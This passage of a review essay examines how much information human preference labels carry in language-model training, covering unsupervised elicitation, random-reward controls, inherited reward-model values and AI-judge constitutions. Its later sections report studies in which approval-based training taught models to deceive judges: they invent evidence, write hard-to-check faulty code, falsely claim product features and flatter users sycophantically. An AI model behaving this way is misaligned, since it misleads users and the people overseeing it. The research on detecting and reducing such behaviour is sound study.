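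Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the method. With the published code, the accuracy of the Alpaca labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. But a much simpler method, which puts the model's own predictions into the next prompt as examples, repeats this, and removes contradictions, worked well. Fine-tuning on the resulting labels closed 91–99% of the gap between the untrained model and one fine-tuned on correct labels. In the discussion of *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, the post that announced the original method, another person who replicated it also found that consistency mattered more than mutual predictability. So the algorithm may not matter much, but the finding that a base model can label these datasets for itself seems solid.

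Unlike the other two results, the Alpaca result concerns human preferences, which have no correct answers. The test compared each prediction with the majority choice of four people. The model trained on coherent labels was 68.0% accurate, and the one trained on crowdsourced labels was 65.5% accurate. If all pairs are equally hard, these figures correspond to about 0.10 and 0.07 bits per verdict, so both models explained only a small part of the variation in people's choices. Some of the rest is noise, but the experiment doesn't show how much is real information about people that neither model learned.

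People's labels can also contain almost no information. Wen and colleagues had five annotators guess which of two blog posts a man had written. The labels for the 48 training examples were right 53.8% of the time, so they contained about 0.2 bits of information in total. The coherence method reached about 80% accuracy, as high as training on correct labels.

### An assistant trained without human preference labels

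Wen and colleagues also tried the method on a commercial scale. They used the base model behind Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of answers for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and trained a reward model on the labels. They then used this reward model to train an assistant through 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with a reward model trained on the human labels that Anthropic, Claude's developer, uses for its products.

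The two assistants did equally well on average. The one without human labels scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding, which may be surprising because answers in mathematics and coding can be checked. The researchers suspect that Anthropic's human labels are especially good for these two subjects. An annotator who works through a proof contributes computation that the base model may not have done. By contrast, people have written at length about what counts as polite or safe.

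A production reward model for Claude 4 Opus scored both assistants, so the result depends on what that model rewards. Human raters might have noticed other differences.

The accuracy of the reward models shows more clearly what the human labels added. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, 5,000 coherent labels did slightly better than 5,000 human ones. This fits the first version of the work, summarised in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, where an assistant based on Haiku did better without human labels than with them. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the human labels did better. On two difficult test sets, most reward models scored close to chance, but the one built from Sonnet and 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

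The stronger base model benefited more from the labels than the weaker one did. It may have been able to learn a distinction from them that the weaker model couldn't represent. If labels only indicated which known behaviour to show, one might expect the stronger model to need them less. The result comes from one comparison between two models, but it counts against the idea that human labels become redundant as base models improve.

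### Preferences that the model has no reason to expect

Wen and colleagues designed a task that the method was bound to fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and made pairs of poems in which only the preferred one contained the word "sun". They asked the model only which poem was better, and its labels were no better than random guesses.

A base model understands the word "sun" and could follow the rule if someone stated it. It lacks only the information that this is the rule. If a person could have any of 10,000 equally plausible tastes in poetry, identifying theirs takes about 13 bits of information, which coherence can't supply. So even labels that only indicate a behaviour the model already knows can contain information that it can't get from its own weights.

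The method can also produce labels that follow a standard nobody chose. The person who replicated it in the discussion of *Unsupervised elicitation of language models* applied it to everyday moral dilemmas. The labels separated restraint and self-care from duty and risk-taking for a moral end. That division is coherent, but it doesn't show which side people prefer.

Worse, an unwanted standard may be more prominent in a model than the wanted one. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested a range of methods that use no labels for the task, including a simpler relative of the original coherence search but not the search itself. When a prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two mathematics solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points.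 Extra punctuation did less harm. Nearly all the methods sorted a collection of political statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked whether the statements were true.

Human labels could settle whether the standard is truth or political leaning, provided they include cases where the two give different labels. If every true statement in the labelled set leans left and every false one leans right, the labels fit both standards equally well. The label on a true statement that leans right would distinguish them, and a few dozen such labels might do more to settle the question than thousands of others.

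Canavan and colleagues also mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political value judgements. Ideally, a method would be confident about the solutions and uncertain about the value judgements, which have no agreed answer, but all the methods were about equally confident on both. A developer who relied on such labels would get a definite political opinion without asking anyone for one.

On moral questions with wide agreement, the results are much better. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied the coherence method to four base models. On a sample of everyday moral judgements, its labels were at least 81% accurate, and fine-tuning on them worked about as well as fine-tuning on human labels. On a second test, with Mistral 7B, accuracy rose from 67% to 96% for commonsense morality but only from 49% to 60% for utilitarian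 questions, such as which of two afternoons was more pleasant. The creators of that test had discarded scenarios on which their annotators disagreed. It therefore measures how well a model knows norms that most of its annotators share, and these are the norms that a large text collection is most likely to contain. (Both collections are public, so the models may also have seen some of the items.)

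*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) helps to explain these successes and failures. It treats coherence as the joint probability that the base model assigns to a set of behaviours, so the most coherent labelling is the one that most resembles what people have written. Such a labelling is an excellent guide to whether lying is harmful, but a poor guide to which poems a particular person likes.

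### Random labels and random rewards as controls

Labelled examples give a model the labels and also show it what the task is and what form the answers take. Examples with random labels serve as a control, because they show the task and the form of the answers without providing the real labels.

By this test, a small number of human preference labels adds very little. Shrivastava and colleagues found that a prompt with one Alpaca example and a random label performed within a percentage point of prompts with the real labels. Real labels did matter on school mathematics, where accuracy levelled off at about 61% with random labels but reached about 68% with correct ones.

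The result changed when Shrivastava and colleagues fine-tuned on about 30,000 examples instead of about 2,000. The models trained on real labels gained about 10 percentage points, while the methods without labels mostly gained nothing, and some fell to 50–55%. This held for both mathematics and preferences. It is what one would expect if labels teach the model something, which is also what the researchers conclude. The researchers didn't run the original coherence method on the larger sets, so it might have done better. Part of what the models learned from the 30,000 preference labels may also have been the annotators' habits.

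Reinforcement learning needs the same control. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) found that random rewards can improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B almost as much as correct ones. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, in a critique of such results, note that in the same paper, rewarding incorrect answers raised accuracy by 24.6 percentage points, more than random rewards did, and rewarding only the answer's format raised it by 16.4. Someone who saw only the 24.6-point gain might have concluded that the labels were good.

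Part of the gain came from the model's existing habit of writing code while reasoning. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of answers containing code rose from about 65% to more than 90%, and that accuracy rose with it. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up, found that an irrelevant prompt improved the same model's result by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. Chandak and colleagues therefore argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model when the latter has a few examples in its prompt.

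The later explanation, proposed in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), is contamination, in which the model had already seen the test problems. That paper also repeated the experiments with an instruction-trained version of the model, which gained very little. According to the summary in *Checking the Checkers*, only correct rewards gave stable improvements on a clean set of problems. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), random rewards helped slightly on a newer test. The same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests that the model had only learned to present its answers in the expected form.

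Contamination probably doesn't explain the gains that Mao and colleagues saw on newly generated problems. They also trained two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of the main training phase and one from slightly later, on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the later version, the earlier one gained 2.9 percentage points on average and the later one gained 13.7. The data were identical, so the difference must come from what the two models already contained.

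A model's score before training is a poor guide to whether it already knows what the labels say. Mao and colleagues found two versions of a model that both solved 3.5% of the problems before training. After training with correct rewards, the best run of one reached 8.5% and the best run of the other reached 55%. A large gain from a low starting score therefore doesn't prove that the labels taught the model the task.

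Any claim that human labels added information should have to pass a test against shuffled labels. Even a clear advantage over shuffled labels wouldn't show that the real ones added information, because they can win by indicating which standard to apply, even if the base model had already learned that standard. Varying the number of labels would help distinguish these two explanations.

### How few bits can change a model

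Reinforcement learning has greatly improved reasoning models, although it supplies very little information per token. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord estimates that during most of the original training, each token provides about 3 bits that the model couldn't predict. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most 1 bit per attempt, as in Schulman's bound. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token if an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, and 0.000001 if it takes a million. Ord puts the overall disadvantage at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

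Human verdicts on ordinary chat answers are near the lower end of this range. One bit for a 300-token answer is about 0.003 bits per token, roughly a thousand times less than in the original training.

The disadvantage is greatest when the model rarely succeeds, because nearly every verdict is then a predictable failure. Reinforcement learning therefore depends on a base model that already succeeds fairly often. Elicitation is thus the most likely explanation for many of reinforcement learning's successes, though a verdict may still teach the model something new.

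Ord calls these figures upper limits and adds that some of the information in web text, such as the exact wording of careless comments, has very little value. He guesses that reinforcement learning can make a model very good at the tasks it trains on but won't bring the breadth that came from training on text about a wide range of subjects. If so, preference labels about one kind of request would affect the model's behaviour on those requests more than on others.

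Two studies from 2026 measured how small a useful change can be. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, froze a language model and trained only a handful of numbers v₁, v₂, … that shift its existing weights:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

W is one of the model's weight matrices. U, Σ and V come from decomposing W, and the P's are fixed random matrices. The 13 trained numbers take 16 bits each, so the whole change fits into 208 bits, or 26 bytes. Training them with reinforcement learning raised the share of school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved from 76% to 91%. Fine-tuning the same 13 numbers on example solutions raised it to only 83%.

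Training used 7,500 problems with four attempts at each, repeated three times, so the rewards contained up to 90,000 bits. Training changed only 13 numbers, so apart from the choice of training settings, the final model can't have retained more than 208 of those bits. That is far too few to store the answers to thousands of problems. The ability to solve them must have been in the model already, and changing the 13 numbers made the model use it more reliably.

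It is less certain how much ability the 13 numbers brought out. Elsewhere in the same paper, the untrained model already scored 88.2% on these problems, so part of the jump from 76% may come from how the test presented them. The results on harder tests are more convincing. Averaged over six tests, training 13 numbers raised the score from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion. Morris and colleagues also note that Qwen models needed smaller changes than Llama models, perhaps because their training data included similar problems.

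*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) starts from base models instead. The hypothesis in its title is that a model learns nearly all its abilities in the original training, and that later training only brings them out. The study measures the length of the shortest program found that adapts a model to a task. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised OLMo 3 32B to 72.2% on school mathematics, although none of the base models had scored above 29.6%. For translation from English to French, 3,992 bits gave a large improvement. For following detailed instructions, the models reached their best results only with programs of about 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

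All these tasks have answers that a program can check or compare with a reference. None of the experiments shows that 26 bytes would be enough to describe what people want from an assistant. The instruction-following result suggests that such a description may take much more, and the poems about the sun show that some of the information in it can't come from the base model.

### Values that reward models inherit

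When human labels leave a question open, the base model's tendencies determine the answer. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

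Llama-based reward models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success". Gemma-based ones did the same for words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". One developer trained a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model on the same preference data, and the first scored variations of "Love" highest while the second scored variations of "Freedom" highest. The base models' probabilities for these words differed in the same way before any preference training.

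The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. More data made it smaller, and closing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. Two reward models by other developers showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method was designed to preserve more of the base model.

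This is a problem for the claim that the base model already has the information in the labels. If two reward models trained on the same people's choices disagree about what those people prefer, at least one is wrong and has filled a gap in the data with an assumption. Most comparisons in these datasets are between whole answers to ordinary requests, and few would depend on whether freedom matters more than love. The datasets may contain tens of thousands of bits of information in total but hardly any about this question.

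Scoring single words is an artificial test, and differences in those scores may not carry over to advice about a job or a divorce. Christian and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar patterns in longer answers. They also found that the difference between Llama and Gemma grows with model size, so better base models wouldn't obviously remove it.

### AI judges with a written constitution

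AI feedback is a harder case, because no person compares any answers. In constitutional AI, one version of this method, people write a list of principles, called the constitution, and a language model judges which of two answers follows them better. These judgments train a reward model in the usual way. AI feedback often works about as well as human feedback. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) reviews one study in which people rated models trained on AI feedback higher for harmlessness than models trained on human feedback. Critics suspect that many such gains come from using a judge that is much stronger than the model being trained.

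One can apply the same accounting as for reward models. Let K be the constitution, X what its writers want, and W everything else that goes into training, including the judge's weights. Then

I(X; policy | W) ≤ I(X; K | W) ≤ H(K)

By Shannon's estimate for English, a 500-word constitution contains about 2,500 bits, most of which concern the wording. The judge can use it to produce a million verdicts, but given W, those verdicts contain at most 2,500 bits about what the constitution's writers want. The constitution contributed even less if the judge would have reached nearly the same verdicts without it.

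Much of the human contribution is therefore in W. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) divides the work similarly. People choose the principles, and the judge's training text supplies evidence of what the words in those principles mean. A principle such as "be respectful" is useful to the judge only because millions of people have written about respect.

If the judge is an existing assistant, W also contains the preference labels from its own training. The Alpaca results in the table above hint at this. GPT-4o's labels gave 65.2% accuracy, almost the same as human annotators' labels, while a base model's coherent labels gave 68.0%. Wen and colleagues suggest that the human data used to train GPT-4o may limit how well it judges helpfulness. If so, replacing annotators with such a judge would reuse old human judgements, including their mistakes.

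A model can also do part of the writing. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.7 turned Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 329 separate criteria, each with a scoring scale and a reference to its source passage. Developers can then weight each criterion independently. Choosing among eight possible weights could add at most 987 bits of new human information, three per criterion. If developers left all the weights at the default, the balance between honesty and helpfulness would depend on how the model interpreted the constitution.

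The constitution can also come from a wider group of people. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) derived principles from people's preference labels, their reasons for those labels and their general statements about how AI should behave. Participants preferred the resulting constitution to one derived from preference labels without the reasons. This fits the earlier point that a stated reason can keep a model from attributing a preference to the wrong feature of an answer.

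People's approval of a principle is weaker evidence than it may seem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) cites a finding from survey research that people readily endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered. Almost everyone agrees that an assistant should respect autonomy, but that agreement provides almost no information about what the assistant should do when a user wants to stop taking their medication.

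The judge's verdict in such a case depends partly on its base model. Given the results on freedom and love, a judge built on Llama and one built on Gemma might well apply the same sentence about autonomy differently. To decide where to ask people, developers could give one constitution to several judges from different model families, accept the unanimous verdicts after checking a sample, and send the disagreements to human annotators. A person's choice is most informative in these disagreements, because neither the constitution nor the training text has settled the answer.

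## What human judgements are informative about

A person who picks one of two answers shows which one they approved of at that moment, with the time and knowledge they had. Developers usually want to know which answer is true, which would serve the user better, or which the person would pick after checking. The approved answer is often the right one by these standards too, and training on human judgements then works well, but in other cases the model learns to win approval instead of meeting those standards.

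One new answer to the leap-year prompt states flatly that every fourth year is a leap year. Another says that this is usually so, but that some century years are probably exceptions. The second is correct, but the first sounds more confident. A judge who doesn't know that 1900 wasn't a leap year may well choose the first, but would switch after briefly checking an encyclopedia. Usefulness is a separate quality that depends on the reader. The exception matters to someone writing calendar software but hardly at all to a child born on 29 February.

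### More labels for the wrong answer

Suppose the confident false answer wins 60% of comparisons. The table shows how likely it is to win a majority as the number of independent labels grows.

| Labels | Chance that most favour the false answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 101 | 98% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9999% |

If judges recognised the true answer but picked the wrong one at random 40% of the time, the table would be the same with the two answers swapped. Averaging removes the random variation around the judges' typical choice, which makes the result more accurate if that choice is right and less accurate if it is wrong.

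A reward model fitted to these labels scores the false answer ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 points higher than the true one. The model correctly predicts what judges choose, so this differs from overoptimisation, where the policy exploits the reward model's mistakes. Training the policy then amplifies the preference for the false answer. If the starting model gives the true answer 80% of the time and the false one 20%, training with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the false answer by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The trained model gives the false answer 94% of the time.

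Each label carries about 0.03 bits about which answer is true, whether judges are right 60% of the time or wrong 60% of the time. Someone who knew that judges lean the wrong way on such questions could reverse their verdicts. But which way the judges lean can't be determined from the labels alone. It has to be learned from another source, such as a small sample of checked answers.

### Errors that survive a quick check

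Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model for human approval makes its errors harder to spot. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two options was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. The judges earned more for correct judgements.

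| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general human preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, human verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so its errors had become more convincing. On the passages, the trained model invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become lazier.

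Wen and colleagues based the programming reward on two easy tests to imitate how their judges worked. That part of the experiment therefore measures what a shallow check rewards, whoever carries it out. The models are also old and small by today's standards.

To fix this, Wen and colleagues replaced the reward with one based on the correct answers. Correctness improved, and the model misled people far less often when it was wrong. This supports giving judges the means to find the right answer, such as reference solutions or thorough tests. Extra time may not be enough, because the judges in the second row had no time limit and the share of wrong answers they accepted still rose by 24 points.

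### Approval before the outcome is known

Advice can please someone at first and cost them money later. To study this, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants in a simulated market. The assistant could see each product's features, but the customer could see at most the prices and had to ask about the rest. Another language model played the customer and judged 10,000 pairs of conversations for training. The researchers scored each outcome −1 if the customer bought a product without the feature they needed, 0 if they bought nothing, and up to 1 if they bought a suitable, cheap product.

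When the judge rated conversations immediately, satisfaction rose throughout training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero, meaning the customers would have done better to buy nothing. One assistant claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, although neither did.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured how such training changed a Llama model's claims. The share of answers claiming that the product had the feature rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the table didn't give the feature's value, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when the table showed that the feature was missing. The model's internal estimates of what was true didn't deteriorate in the same way, so the information was still in the model, but training on approval had taught it not to pass that information on.

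As a remedy, *RLHS* shows the judge a simulated outcome, such as the delivered television and its actual resolution, before asking for a verdict. An assistant can raise a customer's expectations by exaggerating, but it can't influence an outcome that the simulator works out separately. With this change, the value of the purchases rose during training and ended above zero. Human participants in a study also made better purchases and were more satisfied. The method should suit decisions whose consequences are easy to simulate. For advice about a career or a marriage, where consequences are harder to simulate, it would be only as good as the simulator's predictions.

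### Agreement with the user

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) attributes the behaviour to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy (undue agreement and flattery) in check, and that the user ratings probably made the shift worse. It calls this an early assessment and reports no comparison with a model trained without the ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

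The update also generally looked good in standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But that trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are much the same kind of evidence as the new reward, so a model that had learned to please users would be likely to do well. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded positively. It later called this the wrong decision, promised to let such doubts block a release, and began adding tests for sycophancy. The case supports using expert judges, although none of the experts had explicitly named sycophancy as the problem.

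Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training increases agreement with a user's false belief. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the belief. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over the agreeing answers, m₀ the same average over the correcting ones, and Z the average over all answers. At the optimum, the share of agreeing answers changes by

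p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

If the user suggests the false leap-year rule and judges prefer agreement 60% of the time, then with the numbers from the earlier example, the rate of agreement rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × 56.7 / 12.3 ≈ 0.74, from 20% to 94%. Because this increase includes the factor p(1 − p), a model that almost never endorses the false belief is hard to push towards it.

Training doesn't always increase agreement, even when most judges favour it. With weak training, the direction of the change depends on the average log-odds of agreement winning across pairs. If agreement wins 60% of the time in nine pairs but only 2% of the time in a tenth, the average is slightly negative and training reduces agreement.

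Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreeing with the user. They used factual questions in which the user suggested something false or challenged a correct answer, and had the models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers had the higher average score for 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several new answers increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

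It is less clear how much of this comes from human judges. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that an earlier analysis of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons, found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. *From Preference Data to Personalization* separates justified from unjustified agreement by using a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less, in percentage points.

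| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, people favoured agreement more when the user was right. In Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on answers to their own questions, people favoured agreement more when the user was wrong. This fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people reward agreement more when they judge answers to their own prompts, because they may believe the mistake in the prompt. The datasets differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only weak evidence for the conjecture.

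Preference training may not even be the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. On a test of social sycophancy, such as reassuring people who had behaved badly, the base models scored 41–53%. Fine-tuning on example answers raised this to about 75–84%, and after preference training it was 74–88%. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. This is good evidence that preference labels didn't cause most of the sycophancy in these three models. Human judgements may still have contributed indirectly, because fine-tuning sets now consist largely of model-written answers, and some of the models that wrote them may have learned from human approval to agree with users.

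Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is β·ln(m₁/m₀). In the leap-year example this is 0.41, the same as the advantage the judges gave the false answer. Earlier experiments they cite reduced sycophancy with this kind of penalty, but nobody has yet measured what the minimal version preserves. The penalty also requires a way to detect false beliefs, and therefore a source of truth other than approval. *From Preference Data to Personalization* instead recommends changing the data, by recruiting more representative judges and balancing the claims so that agreement isn't rewarded most where users need correction.

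### A preference for familiar text

Many prompts have a large number of equally good answers, and judges still have to pick one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people then tend to choose the more familiar wording, and that this is one reason why preference-trained models repeat themselves. They write the reward as

r(x, y) = true quality + α · ln π₀(y | x)

where π₀ is the base model, whose probabilities measure how typical a text is, and α is the strength of the preference for typical text. For answers of equal quality, the optimal policy is then proportional to π₀ raised to the power 1 + α/β.

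Suppose the base model tells four equally good coffee jokes with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If α equals β, the trained model tells them 53%, 30%, 13% and 3% of the time. If α is five times β, the first joke's share is 84% and the last one almost disappears. This calculation doesn't depend on the number of labels, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that the effect persists as preference data grow.

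Zhang and colleagues tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and helpfulness separately. Both answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. People rated the more typical answer as more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model measured typicality. Typical text may be clearer, so some of this preference could be justified. The estimates use the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so the estimates don't show how strong the narrowing should be.

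The comparison is possible only because HelpSteer asked about correctness separately. A single question about overall quality couldn't have shown whether people preferred an answer because it was right or because it sounded familiar. But even separate ratings can't detect a loss of variety when people rate one answer at a time. A judge who reads one good joke can't know that the model gives everyone the same one. *Generative AI mode collapse* says the problem persists partly because each output looks good on its own and the sameness shows only across many outputs.

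Zhang and colleagues' remedy, which doesn't change the training, is to ask the model for five answers with a probability for each. This made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one answer at a time and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. The stated probabilities may not be what helps, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as just asking for many answers, and sometimes worse. Switching to model judges is unlikely to solve the problem either, because they too favour text that is predictable to them, according to research reviewed in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026).

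### Verdicts without a settled preference

Sometimes a label doesn't record a lasting preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes an annotator who rated the same exchange ("Hello" followed by an offer of help) 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another rated a request for help disabling a reactor's safety systems 100 out of 100 for harmfulness, and a reworded version 0.

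Such swings may not average out the way random label noise does. In a dataset of harmfulness ratings, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may be arithmetic, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether removing these annotators produces better reward models.

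One recommendation is to repeat some questions, both word for word and rephrased, to find out which verdicts are stable. But repetition won't reveal that people understand a question differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical, and each can apply that meaning consistently. More precise questions, asked separately about whether an answer is accurate, kind and practical, would show whether the annotators disagree about the answer or about what "helpful" means.

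### Several groups, one score

People also disagree because they want different things. Suppose half of all users always prefer a short answer and the other half always prefer a long one. Without a record of who gave each label, the labels look like coin tosses, and a reward model scores both answers equally, just as it would if nobody had a preference. If each label includes the user's group, a single label can reveal which group prefers which answer, which is 1 bit of information.

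Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They give the example of a college-admissions assistant whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. If 80% of users gain 1 point of value from other content and 20% gain 10 points from the grant information, the grant information is worth more per user on average (2 points against 0.8), but the other content wins 80% of comparisons. Each label records which content a user prefers but not how much it matters to them.

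Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of all pairs, a standard reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the share of comparisons an answer wins, averaged over the alternatives. This can put one answer first even when a majority of judges prefer another. Suppose 60% of judges rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so it averages 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so it averages 70% and ranks first. Without C, A would win. The developers' choice of which answers to compare can therefore decide which group's preference prevails.

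Judges can also exploit this. If the 60% who like A best pretend to prefer C to B, B's average drops to 40% and A wins.

The proposed remedy is to have the reward model learn a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, where some annotators had been asked to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Their model was trained without the instruction behind each label, but its range was wide where the two criteria conflicted. Marking down answers with a wide range made the reward model much less likely to favour answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The method is more useful when nobody knows why annotators disagree, since here the developers could have recorded the instruction with each label.

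A range of scores can show that people disagree, but a developer still has to decide what the model should do about it. The developer could train separate reward models for different groups, provided the groups' preferences are stable and the developer knows which group a user belongs to. That doesn't settle how an assistant should treat someone it knows nothing about. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledged that no single default could suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

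## Repeated training on outputs that people have selected

People can filter a model's outputs without any developer asking them to. If someone has a chatbot write five birthday poems and posts the best one, they have filtered with an acceptance rate of 20%, and a later model may train on that poem. If people also choose among the later model's poems, the effects of their choices accumulate from one model to the next. This selection might protect a series of models from the decline that repeated training on generated data can cause, but it also changes what the models produce.

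### Model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy that occurs when each model in a series trains on the previous model's outputs. Shumailov and colleagues described it in 2023 and published the result in *Nature* in 2024. Rare outputs tend to disappear first because a finite sample may contain none of them, so the next model has no examples of them to learn from.

*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) restates the simplest case, in which the model is a bell curve. One fits the curve to n numbers, draws n new numbers from it, fits a new curve to those, and repeats. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but the variance still shrinks towards zero over many rounds, because a fall of 10% followed by a rise of 10% leaves 99%. With n = 100, a typical run loses half its variance in about 70 rounds.

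If each round instead adds its numbers to all the earlier ones, including the original real data, the expected variance levels off at sin(π/√n)/(π/√n) of its starting value, which is 98% for n = 100.

### The argument that web users prevent collapse

In *Model Collapse Won't Happen*, Gwern (2022) argues that people don't post a random sample of what image generators such as DALL·E 2 produce. They share, edit and copy the good pictures, and mock the bad ones under tags such as "#dall-e-fail". Web data would then show future models which outputs people liked and which they considered mistakes. Even people who can't draw can make these judgements, because it is easier to recognise a good picture than to make one.

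If this is right, web users add new information to the training loop, and the amount depends on how they choose what to post. A person who posts the best of four generated pictures adds up to 2 bits, while a website that automatically publishes everything a model writes adds none.

Some evidence suggests that people choose what to post. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) cites JourneyDB, a dataset of pictures from the image generator Midjourney. Midjourney offers four versions of each picture, and JourneyDB contains only those that users chose to enlarge. However, a user may enlarge a picture because it is funny or strange. People also post text to advertise something or to win an argument, and neither purpose requires the text to be true. Gwern gives no measurements of how closely posting follows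 quality.

The choices may also come from a narrow group. According to the documentation of Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a set of human ratings of generated images, the raters were mostly from Western, educated and rich societies. A reward model trained on these ratings then selected images for the LAION-Aesthetics datasets, so the taste of a few people influenced the selection of far more images than they had seen.

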